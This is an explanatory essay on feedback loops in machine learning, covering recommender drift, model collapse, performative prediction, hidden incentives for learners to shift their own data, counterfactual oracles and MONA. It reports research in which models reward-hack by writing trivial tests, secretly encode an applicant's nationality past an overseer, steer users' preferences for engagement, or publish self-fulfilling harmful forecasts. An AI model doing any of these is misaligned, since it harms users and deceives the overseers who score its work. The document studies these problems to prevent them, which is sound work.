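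### When interest itself drifts

Assuming that tastes are fixed rules out the possibility that repeated exposure changes what people like, which worries many critics. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) examines when a user's interest in an item would rise or fall without limit. It treats interest as a number that sets the probability of a click. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73% and 5 gives 99.3%, so a user whose interest moves without limit ends up clicking almost always or almost never.

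In their simulation, a user's interest in an item rises by a small step δ with each click and falls by δ each time the user ignores the item. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time and ignores the item 27% of the time, so interest rises by an average of 0.46δ per showing. At −1, it falls by the same amount on average. Interest that is above or below zero therefore tends to move further from zero.

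The paper proves two general results about an item that the system keeps showing forever:

- Interest will stray past any limit, though it may come back, if it always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Jiang and colleagues call this weak degeneracy.
- Interest will run off to one extreme and stay there if, in addition, each step has a maximum size and the average step points outwards by at least a fixed amount whenever interest is far from zero. This is strong degeneracy.

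The condition for weak degeneracy is mild enough to include cases without runaway interest. If people tire of what they click, so that each click lowers interest and each refusal restores it, interest stays near zero almost all the time, but a long enough run of chance events will eventually take it past any limit. Strong degeneracy is the result that matters for the debate, and it holds only if exposure reinforces interest. The simulation draws each item's δ at random from −0.01 to 0.01. Jiang and colleagues say that interest in every item then goes to an extreme, but their theorem implies this only for items with a positive δ. Interest in the others stays near zero almost all the time, as it does when people tire of what they click.

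In a simpler version of the model with no randomness, interest after each showing is (1 + k) times the previous interest plus a constant. Interest settles when k is between −2 and 0 and grows exponentially when k is positive. The same kind of contraction condition determines whether retraining converges. The model doesn't determine the sign of k for real people, which may well differ between war news and recipes.

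When items reinforce a user's interests, how fast those interests drift depends on the recommender. Jiang and colleagues simulated one user and 100 items, showing five at a time for 5,000 rounds. The recommender that always showed the five items with the highest δ caused the fastest drift, followed by one that knew the user's interests exactly. Two standard learning algorithms that balance known favourites against trying other items caused slower drift, and random recommendation caused the slowest. Except under random recommendation, both what the user saw and what the user liked most soon narrowed to five items. Better predictions made the drift faster, even though the recommender that knew the user's interests aimed only to show the items the user currently liked best.

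Adding a little random noise to the accurate recommender made things worse, because it helped the system find the items that reinforced interest most. More noise slowed the drift. Randomness can't stop the drift if the catalogue is fixed, however, because at least one of a limited number of items must keep reappearing forever. Combining constant exploration with a catalogue that grew linearly with time worked best. Even with a growing catalogue, the two recommenders with perfect knowledge still drove interest to extremes, because they kept recommending the same favourites instead of new items.

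Jiang and colleagues list two limits of their work. Interest can't be observed directly, so a platform would need a good proxy for it, and their model treats items and users as independent of each other. The model also treats users as passive. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model users who can notice the platform's influence and consume less in response. In their model, this prevents or limits unwanted shifts of opinion while users still benefit from the platform. The result is mathematical, with numerical illustrations, and doesn't show how many real users would notice the influence.

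### Do people's choices become narrower or broader?

Newer simulations start from real purchase records and retrain the recommender as simulated choices accumulate. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Amazon's online shop. In its simulations, the feedback loop increased the variety of what each customer bought but reduced the variety across all customers combined, and demand concentrated on a few popular products. With some recommenders, customers' purchases also became more alike over time.

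These findings are compatible because they describe different things. Suppose one customer buys five cookbooks, another buys five thrillers and a third buys five histories. Later, all three buy the same five bestsellers, which include cookbooks, thrillers and histories. Each customer's range has widened, but the number of different titles sold has dropped from 15 to 5.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports the opposite for individuals. Its simulations also retrain the recommender and hold constant how often users follow the recommendations. Under those conditions, each person's variety shrank over time with every recommender and dataset tested. Following recommendations more or less often mainly changed the starting level and had little effect on the decline.

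The two studies disagree about whether recommenders increase or decrease the variety each customer consumes, and neither settles the question for real shops. Timing may explain part of the conflict. A recommender might widen each customer's range when a shop first introduces it and then narrow that range month by month, so comparing it with no recommender would give a different answer from comparing over time. Differences in measurement may also contribute, since *T-RECS* surveyed 14 earlier simulation studies and found that each used its own metrics. The studies agree more about the market as a whole, where Chaney and colleagues and Barlacchi and colleagues both found that recommenders can make consumption more unequal.

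### Models trained on generated text

A language model predicts the next word or part of a word from the text before it. People publish much of what these models write, and developers collect published text to train later models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues warned that repeated training on generated text makes models degenerate, an effect known as model collapse. Hardt describes one form of collapse as a loss of support, in which some of what the original text contained disappears from the model's output altogether.

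This collapse must come from finite samples and imperfect fitting, not from the loop itself. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the token that came next. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the model that minimizes this loss exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text. If all of that text comes from the previous model, the new model is identical to the old one, and Hardt's equations confirm that this ideal model stays the same over any number of rounds.

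A model trained on a finite sample also learns that sample's random errors. Suppose people use a certain word 10% of the time in some context, and each model learns from 1,000 examples of that context. The first model, trained on human text, might learn a frequency of 11% by chance. The second model learns from the first model's output, so its sample is centred on 11%, and sampling adds a new random error. Nothing pulls the frequency back to 10%, so it drifts until the word either disappears or becomes the only one the models use in that context.

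Rare expressions disappear first. If people use a phrase once in 1,000 times, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 doesn't contain it. A model that copied the sample exactly would never produce the phrase, and neither would later models trained only on its output.

Imperfect fitting can do the same more steadily. If each model produces a rare phrase at only 90% of its frequency in the training text, ten rounds of training on generated text reduce the phrase to about 35% of its original frequency, and further rounds reduce it to almost nothing.

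### What real data can repair

The usual reply to the collapse result is that developers keep their real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse doesn't occur if each round adds generated text to the real text and keeps both. Hardt's analysis gives exact formulas for the ideal model that distinguish two ways of using real data.

In the simpler arrangement, each round's training text is a mixture of fresh real text and output from the latest model. If λ is the generated share, then for every context

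new model = (1 − λ) × real frequencies + λ × old model.

Each round therefore multiplies the model's error by λ. If 90% of the text is generated, the error falls by 10% per round and halves in about seven rounds. The model still converges to the real frequencies when only a tenth of the data is real, because that tenth always moves it toward them, while the generated text only reproduces the model's current frequencies.

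The error still disappears even if the share of fresh real data shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares over all rounds add up to infinity. This happens if the share is a half in the first round, then a third, then a quarter and so on. If it starts at 10% and halves every round, the shares add up to only 20%, and about 81% of the original error remains forever.

In the other arrangement, developers keep all the old text, including what models generated. Hardt shows that the error then shrinks only as a power of the number of rounds, roughly t^(−r), where t is the number of rounds and r is the share of real text in what each round adds. If that share is 10%, halving the error takes about 1,000 rounds, and cutting it to a tenth takes about ten billion. By round 100, the real text added in that round makes up only about 0.1% of the pool, so it can hardly change the model.

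This is compatible with the claim that keeping all the data protects models, because the two results concern different errors. Hardt's formula describes how fast an ideal model loses an error it started with, while the collapse experiments concern errors that finite samples add along the way. For the example of the 10% word, the table compares the typical sampling error (the standard deviation) under each arrangement after 100 rounds of 1,000 examples each, assuming that every model fits its sample perfectly.

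| Training text in each round | Typical error in the word's frequency |
|---|---|
| Output of the latest model only | 9.3 points, and growing |
| 90% output of the latest model, 10% fresh real text | 2.2 points |
| The original real text plus all generated text so far | 1.2 points |
| For comparison: one model trained once on real text | 0.9 points |

Keeping all earlier text in the training pool works best here, even though no new real text arrives after the first round. Each new batch of generated text is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so its random errors have less effect. The pool behaves like the urn in the policing example with equal rates and many starting balls, where the final split stays close to the initial one. This stability helps if the first model learned from good data, but otherwise it preserves that model's faults.

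Real data also don't remove the effect of imperfect fitting. For the model that gives a rare phrase 90% of its frequency in the training text, including 10% real text in every round keeps the phrase from vanishing, but it settles at 47% of its true frequency. With half real text, it settles at 82%. Mixing in real data therefore prevents collapse in the sense that errors stop growing, but the resulting model may still be noticeably worse than one trained on real text alone.

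### When human writing changes too

Hardt's formulas assume a source of real text whose frequencies don't depend on the model, an assumption that is getting harder to satisfy. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took argumentative essays that 86 university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Each student had revised a first draft after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three commercial language models and compared the results.

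The students' own revisions were small and changed the meaning of their essays in various directions. The models made large changes that moved the essays in a common direction, towards a kind of essay that no student had written, even when told only to correct the grammar. In one case, a model reversed a student's conclusion that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh their drawbacks.

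The same paper reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a language model. Extensive use was associated with an increase of nearly 70% in essays that took no side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people without a strong opinion may have used it more. The comparison of revised drafts is stronger evidence because it starts from identical texts.

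The study did not train any new models on the edited text, so it doesn't demonstrate a loop. If developers did train on such text, Hardt's formula implies that retraining would converge to the frequencies of the fresh text, however small its share. If editing tools have shifted what people publish, the models would converge to the shifted writing, and adding more recent human text wouldn't correct this. Adding text from before the tools existed would correct it, but that text doesn't cover recent events.

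People may also repeat a model's phrasing without shifting it further. If half of the fresh text echoes the latest model, a training set with 10% fresh text contains only 5% that is independent. Errors then shrink by 5% per round instead of 10%, so they take about twice as long to shrink by the same amount.

### Predictions about AI that enter the training data

Language models train on what people write about AI, much of which is prediction. Forecasts, novels and news reports describe AI systems that deceive their makers or, less often, behave well. A model trained on this text learns how such passages usually continue. If developers then use it as an AI assistant, it may apply those patterns to its own behavior, and the forecast would help cause what it describes. Unlike an election poll, the forecast could have this effect even if no person read it.

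The strength of the loop depends on how strongly text about AI influences the model's behaviour. As an invented example, suppose that 10% of the relevant text forecasts that AI systems will cheat 30% of the time, while the other 90% accurately reports how current systems behave. Suppose also that the rest of the model's training would by itself produce a cheating rate of 2%. If the text determined behaviour completely, repeated retraining would settle at a rate of 30%, and the forecasts would look accurate. If the text and the rest of the training had equal influence, the rate would settle at about 4.5%.

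Fresh human text counters model collapse, but here it sustains the effect. People keep writing the forecasts whatever the models do, so retraining keeps pulling the models back toward them. To weaken the loop, a developer would have to change the training mixture, for example by filtering out the forecasts or adding accounts of AI systems that behave well, or strengthen the later training that shapes behavior.

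Hardt's theorem doesn't determine how large the carry-over is, because it concerns the probability of the next token in a given context, and a story about an AI system is a different context from a request to an assistant. Measuring the carry-over requires models that differ only in how much of this text they were trained on. Their behavior should be compared both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Accurate forecasts alone are poor evidence either way, as with Merton's prophet.

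## When a learner gains by changing its own inputs

The loops in policing, recommendation and generated text amplify themselves even though the model isn't rewarded for this, but some training methods do reward a model for shifting its own data. In the coin example, retraining moved away from the forecast of 0.9, which was optimal though inaccurate. Other methods, using the same loss function, would move towards it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the shifts a learner causes in its own data and built small tests to find which training methods teach it to cause them.

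Krueger and colleagues' main example is a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by steering, which here means changing who visits the site or what interests them so that clicks become easier to predict. For a news site, the researchers count this as cheating, because the company specified the result it wanted but not the acceptable means. Nobody can list every unacceptable means in advance, so the researchers look for training methods that don't teach systems to use them.

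### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour from the training method more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner does it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

Suppose a news site can predict sports fans' clicks more easily than general readers' clicks. If the site scores its model on accuracy, there is an incentive to drive general readers away. The incentive stays hidden while the site trains on one click at a time, because nothing in the training connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's visitors. Then the site starts training ten models, each on its own group of visitors, and keeps whichever is most accurate at the end of the month. A model that happened to bore general readers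 in the first week has visitors who are easier to predict by the fourth, so it is more likely to be kept. The new selection step reveals the incentive, although the site is still measuring accuracy. The models might still not learn to drive general readers away, for example because it is too hard to learn which articles have that effect.

Plain retraining hides a learner's incentive to change its own data because the gradient it follows lacks the data-shift term that Izzo and colleagues add to find the performative optimum. An outer training loop that compares whole models and keeps the best unintentionally restores the effect of that term, because each model is scored on data it helped produce. The score therefore reflects both how well the model predicts and how it changes the data.

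A learner can still change its own inputs by accident when its incentive to do so is hidden. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding the learner for keeping users' preferences the same, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence.

### Two tests simple enough to fail clearly

If a complicated system doesn't pursue an incentive, the task may have been too hard. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", the programming term for small checks on one part of a program. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

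In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the learner is meant to predict zero for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first is exactly zero if the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, and otherwise has a fixed variance.

Suppose the first number's variance is also 1 when it varies. Predicting c for a number with mean 0 and variance 1 has an expected squared error of 1 + c². A learner that predicts each number's mean therefore has a total error of 2 per round. Always predicting 0.51 for the second number raises the error on it by 0.26, to 1.26, but eliminates the error of 1 on the first.

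Gradient descent doesn't find this reduction in loss. The slope for the second prediction depends only on how far that prediction was from the second number, and on average it pulls the prediction back to zero. Predicting zero for both numbers is performatively stable, but the optimal second prediction is just above 0.5.

The other test uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes actions and learns from the rewards that follow. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action, and its rewards are:

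| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, one that always cooperates gets 0, and one that alternates averages −1/4. If the agent weights the next round's reward by γ relative to the current one, cooperating gives a higher total reward when γ is above 1/2.

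The researchers set γ to 0, which should produce a myopic learner, one trained only on the immediate result of each action. Such a learner passes the test by defecting. Cooperating counts as failure because it represents accepting a worse score now to change the conditions under which the learner will earn later scores.

### Population-based training fails the tests

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate, the size of each training step. It has three repeating stages:

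1. Many learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The program scores every learner and overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.
3. It makes small random changes to the learners' settings, and training resumes.

The outer loop copies the learners' parameters as well as their settings, so it can directly select a learner that happens to distort its predictions or cooperate. In these tests, the score was the result of the last step in each interval.

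The learners often failed both tests when the population was large and the interval was short, even though each learner's myopic training was unchanged. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an extreme case that does well by cooperating, and a shorter interval gives the program more chances to copy it.

A longer time horizon explains part of the result. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated when the interval was longer than one step but not when it was one step.

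Population-based training caused failures even with an interval of one step, where selection uses only the latest reward. That reward still depends on what the agent did in the previous round, and an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated then too. Selecting for high current rewards therefore tends to favor agents that were already cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five cooperating agents, each earning 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the program copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy earns 1/2, because its predecessor had cooperated, but the original defector earns −1/2. If the example continues under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 in the third round while the other three agents earn 0. The program then starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators, and by the sixth round all five agents cooperate again. An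 agent gains from switching to defection for only one round, so defection can't take over the population.

### A myopic learner that learned from its own habits

The same correlation can mislead a single learner with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Their agent gave no weight to future rewards and chose its action at random in a tenth of rounds.

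If the agent's previous action were equally likely to be cooperating or defecting, the average reward would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the agent would learn to defect. But its actions come in runs, so while it is defecting, nearly every defection follows another and earns −1/2, which lowers its estimate of the reward for defecting. When that estimate falls below the one for cooperating, the agent switches and soon earns 0 per round. Its occasional random defections then earn 1/2 and raise the estimate for defecting until the agent briefly switches back. The two estimates stay close, and the agent cooperates most of the time.

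In three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated in 80 to 90% of rounds. In all, 10 of 30 runs failed the test, and failures persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. To get this result, they had to start the agent with one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that Q-learning usually fails.

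### A toy news site, and a remedy that worked only in the tests

The news recommender in the same paper has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. If users of that type like the top article, more of them come back, which changes the mix of visitors. Each time the recommender puts an article at the top, that user type's interest in its topic also rises, to imitate the finding that people are more likely to believe a story they have already seen. Both kinds of shift happen however the recommender learns, so the experiment tests only whether an outer loop increases them.

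The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. In the version with population-based training, the program copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate every ten steps. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner. The mix of visitors and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type after a few hundred steps.

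Some of the extra shift could come from faster learning, since a more accurate recommender puts more appealing articles on top. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy and more above it. They conclude that only fairly strong learners pick up the revealed incentive. However, the comparison pools all trials and time steps, so recommenders with the same accuracy may have been at different stages of training. The results also held only if the starting mix of users was roughly even and that mix could change faster than users' interests. The researchers call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality".

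One proposed remedy is context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then raises the next score of whichever rival takes its place. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons of the learners, no learner returns to a copy during that time.

Context swapping brought failures in both unit tests down to nearly the level of ordinary training, although agents in a population of ten with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped the Q-learning agent from cooperating in most rounds. On the toy news site, it made little difference to how fast or how far users shifted under population-based training. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this problem because the copies drift apart, so the best predictions for one group of users are wrong for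 another. The method also wouldn't help a pollster, who has only one electorate and so has no copies to swap between.

### Which self-fulfilling forecast does training select?

The AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story in 2019 about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built only to predict accurately. If it predicts that a stock will rise, people buy the stock and the price rises. A forecast that the stock would fall might also have come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine what the machine should predict.

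Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which three different forecasts come true. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Readers react to the forecast, and the actual probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

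The second part is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so each of these forecasts is exactly right once published. The table gives the expected squared loss for these three forecasts and two others.

| Published probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

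Retraining replaces each forecast with the frequency of runs that followed it. A newspaper that starts by forecasting a 59% chance of a run ends up at 10%, while one that starts at 61% ends up at 90%, so the starting forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive. Searching all forecasts for the lowest loss gives 100%, which makes a run almost certain and therefore easy to predict. Neither method accounts for the depositors' interests, but the search selects the forecast with the worst outcome for them.

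Whether a forecaster learns to exploit its influence on the outcome can depend on a technical detail of training, according to Treutlein and Hudson in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Ordinary gradient training treats the outcome as fixed, so under suitable conditions it converges to a forecast that comes true. Policy gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, try varied forecasts and make the high-scoring ones more likely. They reinforce a forecast equally whether it scored well through good judgment or by causing a predictable outcome, so these methods push the learner toward the performative optimum. A developer could therefore reveal the incentive to influence outcomes by switching to reinforcement learning, even with the same score.

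Making the learner myopic would not help in the newspaper example. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the benefit of an action comes in the next round, so a method that ignores later rounds can miss it. But a published forecast affects the outcome it is scored on, so a reinforcement learner with γ = 0 would still get the highest reward by predicting a run with certainty.

Language models first learn from text that people have already written, which their predictions can't change. Treutlein and Hudson point out that steering brings no advantage in such training, so a model may never learn to do it. They add that a trained model could still behave differently in new situations. To check for steering, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that researchers will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be.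 If the model kept naming experiments with obvious results, that would be a reason to suspect steering.

Another line of defence is that the machine may not identify itself as the forecaster. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) considers a machine whose model of the world includes the Predict-O-Matic but doesn't single it out as the machine itself. Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that this might not be enough because the machine may believe in highly accurate predictors. If it expects such a predictor to announce a bank run, it has reason to expect a run, and the same goes for calm. Either belief supports itself, even if the machine never identifies itself as the predictor.

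### Can a better score make honesty pay?

Squared loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who has no influence on the outcome gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this no longer holds once forecasts affect outcomes. If outcomes respond to forecasts in a way that is smooth and in a certain sense random, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from it, except possibly at the extremes of the range. In a simulation with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

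For yes-or-no questions, a designer can choose a score whose best forecast is as close to accurate as desired, provided that the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But such a score must penalise the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the required accuracy rises. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near one half. If several forecasts would come true, the highest or the lowest of them still scores best. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts.

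Dividing the influence among many forecasters works better. Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simple prediction market that publishes an average of its traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each has in the market. A trader with a small share barely moves the average, so it gains little by distorting its forecast. If every trader is small, the published forecast is close to one that comes true. A large trader can make the published average wrong, even though the small traders still predict the event accurately.

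### Forecasts of a world in which nobody reads them

An oracle, in writing about AI safety, is a system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. The oracle gives its answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it. Hiding is rare.
2. If the answer stays visible, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
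3. If the draw hides the answer, an automatic system waits for the event and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Nobody ever reads it.

Influencing readers can't raise the reward, because the reward is always zero when there are readers. The best answer is the forecast that would be accurate if nobody saw it. For the bank, that is the probability of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast, so the oracle doesn't have to choose among the three forecasts that come true.

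Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If the network's prediction is published, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the network should predict 6, and the company earns 7.8 if that prediction is published. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

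This kind of error is welcome when the forecast is a warning, as with the collision alarm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks. The oracle would be less useful to an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit.

The design has practical drawbacks. If the draw hides one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only one question in 100. Users can't ask a second oracle a question whose answer was hidden, because the first oracle could then earn its reward for predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The automatic system must also be able to measure the outcome, so a question about whether a medical treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is hidden. The argument also assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*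 describes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model the system uses for planning, so users don't have to lose real answers.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish designs of this kind, which remove an incentive, from ordinary training, which only hides it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also shows that the counterfactual oracle's reward doesn't depend on how its answer affects the actual world. An outer loop that selected oracles by that reward would therefore not favor those that steer events. But a company that kept the oracle whose published forecasts had been most accurate would bring the incentive back.

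### Short-horizon training for language models

The learners in the unit tests had only one or two parameters. Researchers have since asked whether myopic training can prevent a similar problem in language models that act in several steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. The early actions often change the inputs or the scoring of the later ones.

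Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval trains an agent by scoring each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can look any distance ahead, but its judgment must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The agent can still learn to plan, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

In one experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a reward for writing valid and correct tests for a programming task, then another for writing code that passed those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, which its code could easily pass without solving the task. Under MONA, it got a lower reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests. The researchers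 had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, and they think this affected how it learned.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality without mentioning it, by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's decision often changed. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

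MONA fails if real outcomes enter the overseer's judgment. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers judged each rewritten application by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The model being trained learned to encode nationality in the tone of the text, and the fixed copy responded to it. An outer loop has a similar effect in the unit tests, where a score that depends on later results brings back an incentive that myopic training had hidden. By the same reasoning, a developer who trained many models with MONA and kept the one with the best final results could bring the problem back.

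MONA may also produce weaker agents, because it gives up strategies that work for reasons no overseer could foresee. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would not have approved of the move in advance, so MONA would probably not have taught it. For the systems of early 2025, the researchers consider MONA unnecessary and advise better monitoring instead. They recommend studying it for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

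MONA also does not help with hacks that take a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. A forecast that brings about its own outcome is also a single step, so MONA would not stop the newspaper's AI from predicting that a bank run is certain. The overseer would have to recognize the danger from the forecast itself, before any depositor read it.

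## How long-term optimisation can reward changing what users want

A myopic learner usually gains nothing by changing its users, but a recommender trained for long-run engagement can gain from it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell popularised this argument. In a 2022 World Economic Forum interview, *What is AI?*, he says that the way to maximise clicks is to send people "a chain of content that turns them into somebody else", someone more likely to click on whatever comes next, rather than things they already like. He says that mathematical models predict this, but that social media companies keep private the data that would show whether it happens.

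Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, extends the worry to any machine that tries to satisfy human preferences, since it may gradually change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. He compares this to the way propaganda makes people comply with those in power.

For recommenders, the argument needs four premises:

1. What people want responds to what the system shows them.
2. Some wants bring the system more reward than others.
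3. Training covers a long enough period for the system to collect the extra reward.
4. Training can find the recommendations that produce the change.

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the first two premises make the incentive present and the third reveals it. The fourth determines whether the system pursues it. None of these premises requires anyone at the company to intend the result.

### A viewer with two possible tastes

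Suppose a video site earns reward for each minute watched. A viewer likes either gardening or true crime, and watches for this long:

| Viewer's current taste | Minutes of a gardening video | Minutes of a crime video |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 5 | 2 |
| True crime | 1 | 8 |

Suppose also that each crime video has a 20% chance of permanently turning a gardening fan into a crime fan. A one-step learner compares 5 minutes for a gardening video with 2 minutes for a crime video, so it always shows this viewer gardening videos.

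A learner with a longer horizon also counts the minutes from later videos. Showing one crime video loses 3 minutes now, but there is a 20% chance that every later video will then bring 8 minutes instead of 5, an expected gain of 0.6 minutes per later video. Showing the crime video therefore increases the expected total if more than five videos are still to come. Over 100 videos, a site that shows only gardening gets 500 minutes, while one that shows only crime gets about 770.

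As in the prisoner's dilemma test, γ is the weight on each reward relative to the one before it. The total reward in this example is:

| γ | Gardening videos only | Crime videos only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 58.6 |
| 0.99 | 500 | 771 |

The better policy changes when γ passes five sixths, or about 0.83. The viewer, the videos and what the site measures are the same in every row. The reward does not depend on whether the viewer is glad to have changed.

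### Where each premise is weakest

The first premise is hard to check because a recommender may uncover a taste without creating it. A gardening fan who starts watching crime videos may always have liked crime stories but never come across them. The site's records would look the same in both cases. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, assume that every recommender influences preferences to some degree, but they note that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. The size of the influence matters. If a crime video converted 2% of gardening fans instead of 20%, it would be worth recommending only with more than 50 videos to come, and at 0.1% it would take more than 1,000.

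The second premise fails if changing people drives them away. Suppose each crime video has some chance of making a gardening fan leave the site for good, which loses 5 minutes on every later video. If that chance is 12% or more, the expected loss is at least as large as the 0.6-minute gain, so steering is never worthwhile. Some tastes could still plausibly be worth more than others. Carroll and colleagues mention that a site may have more content for some tastes, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones.

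One objection to the third premise is that most large recommenders don't train on long-run results. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues (2025) at Pinterest write that existing systems commonly prioritise immediate feedback, and that reinforcement learning remains rare in large-scale online recommendation. This is a good reason to doubt that the mechanism explains much of what social media has done so far. It is a weaker reason for reassurance, because an outer loop that keeps the models with the best long-run user retention can reveal the incentive again.

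The fourth premise may be the most doubtful for current systems. A recommender can gain most by finding things a person already likes. The extra gain from changing what that person wants is probably small and noisy, and the learner would have to trace it back to a video recommended weeks earlier. Extreme content may also get clicks straight away, so a feed full of it is not evidence that the system has learned to change what users want.

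### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested the fourth premise in a small simulation. They use "user tampering" to mean that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement.

A recommender can observe what users click, but not why. Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for them, yet they will react differently to an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add the user's actual interests to the model as a hidden variable. A recommendation can affect these interests, and the interests affect later clicks, which produce reward. If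 the system can raise its reward this way, it can learn to tamper with users' interests.

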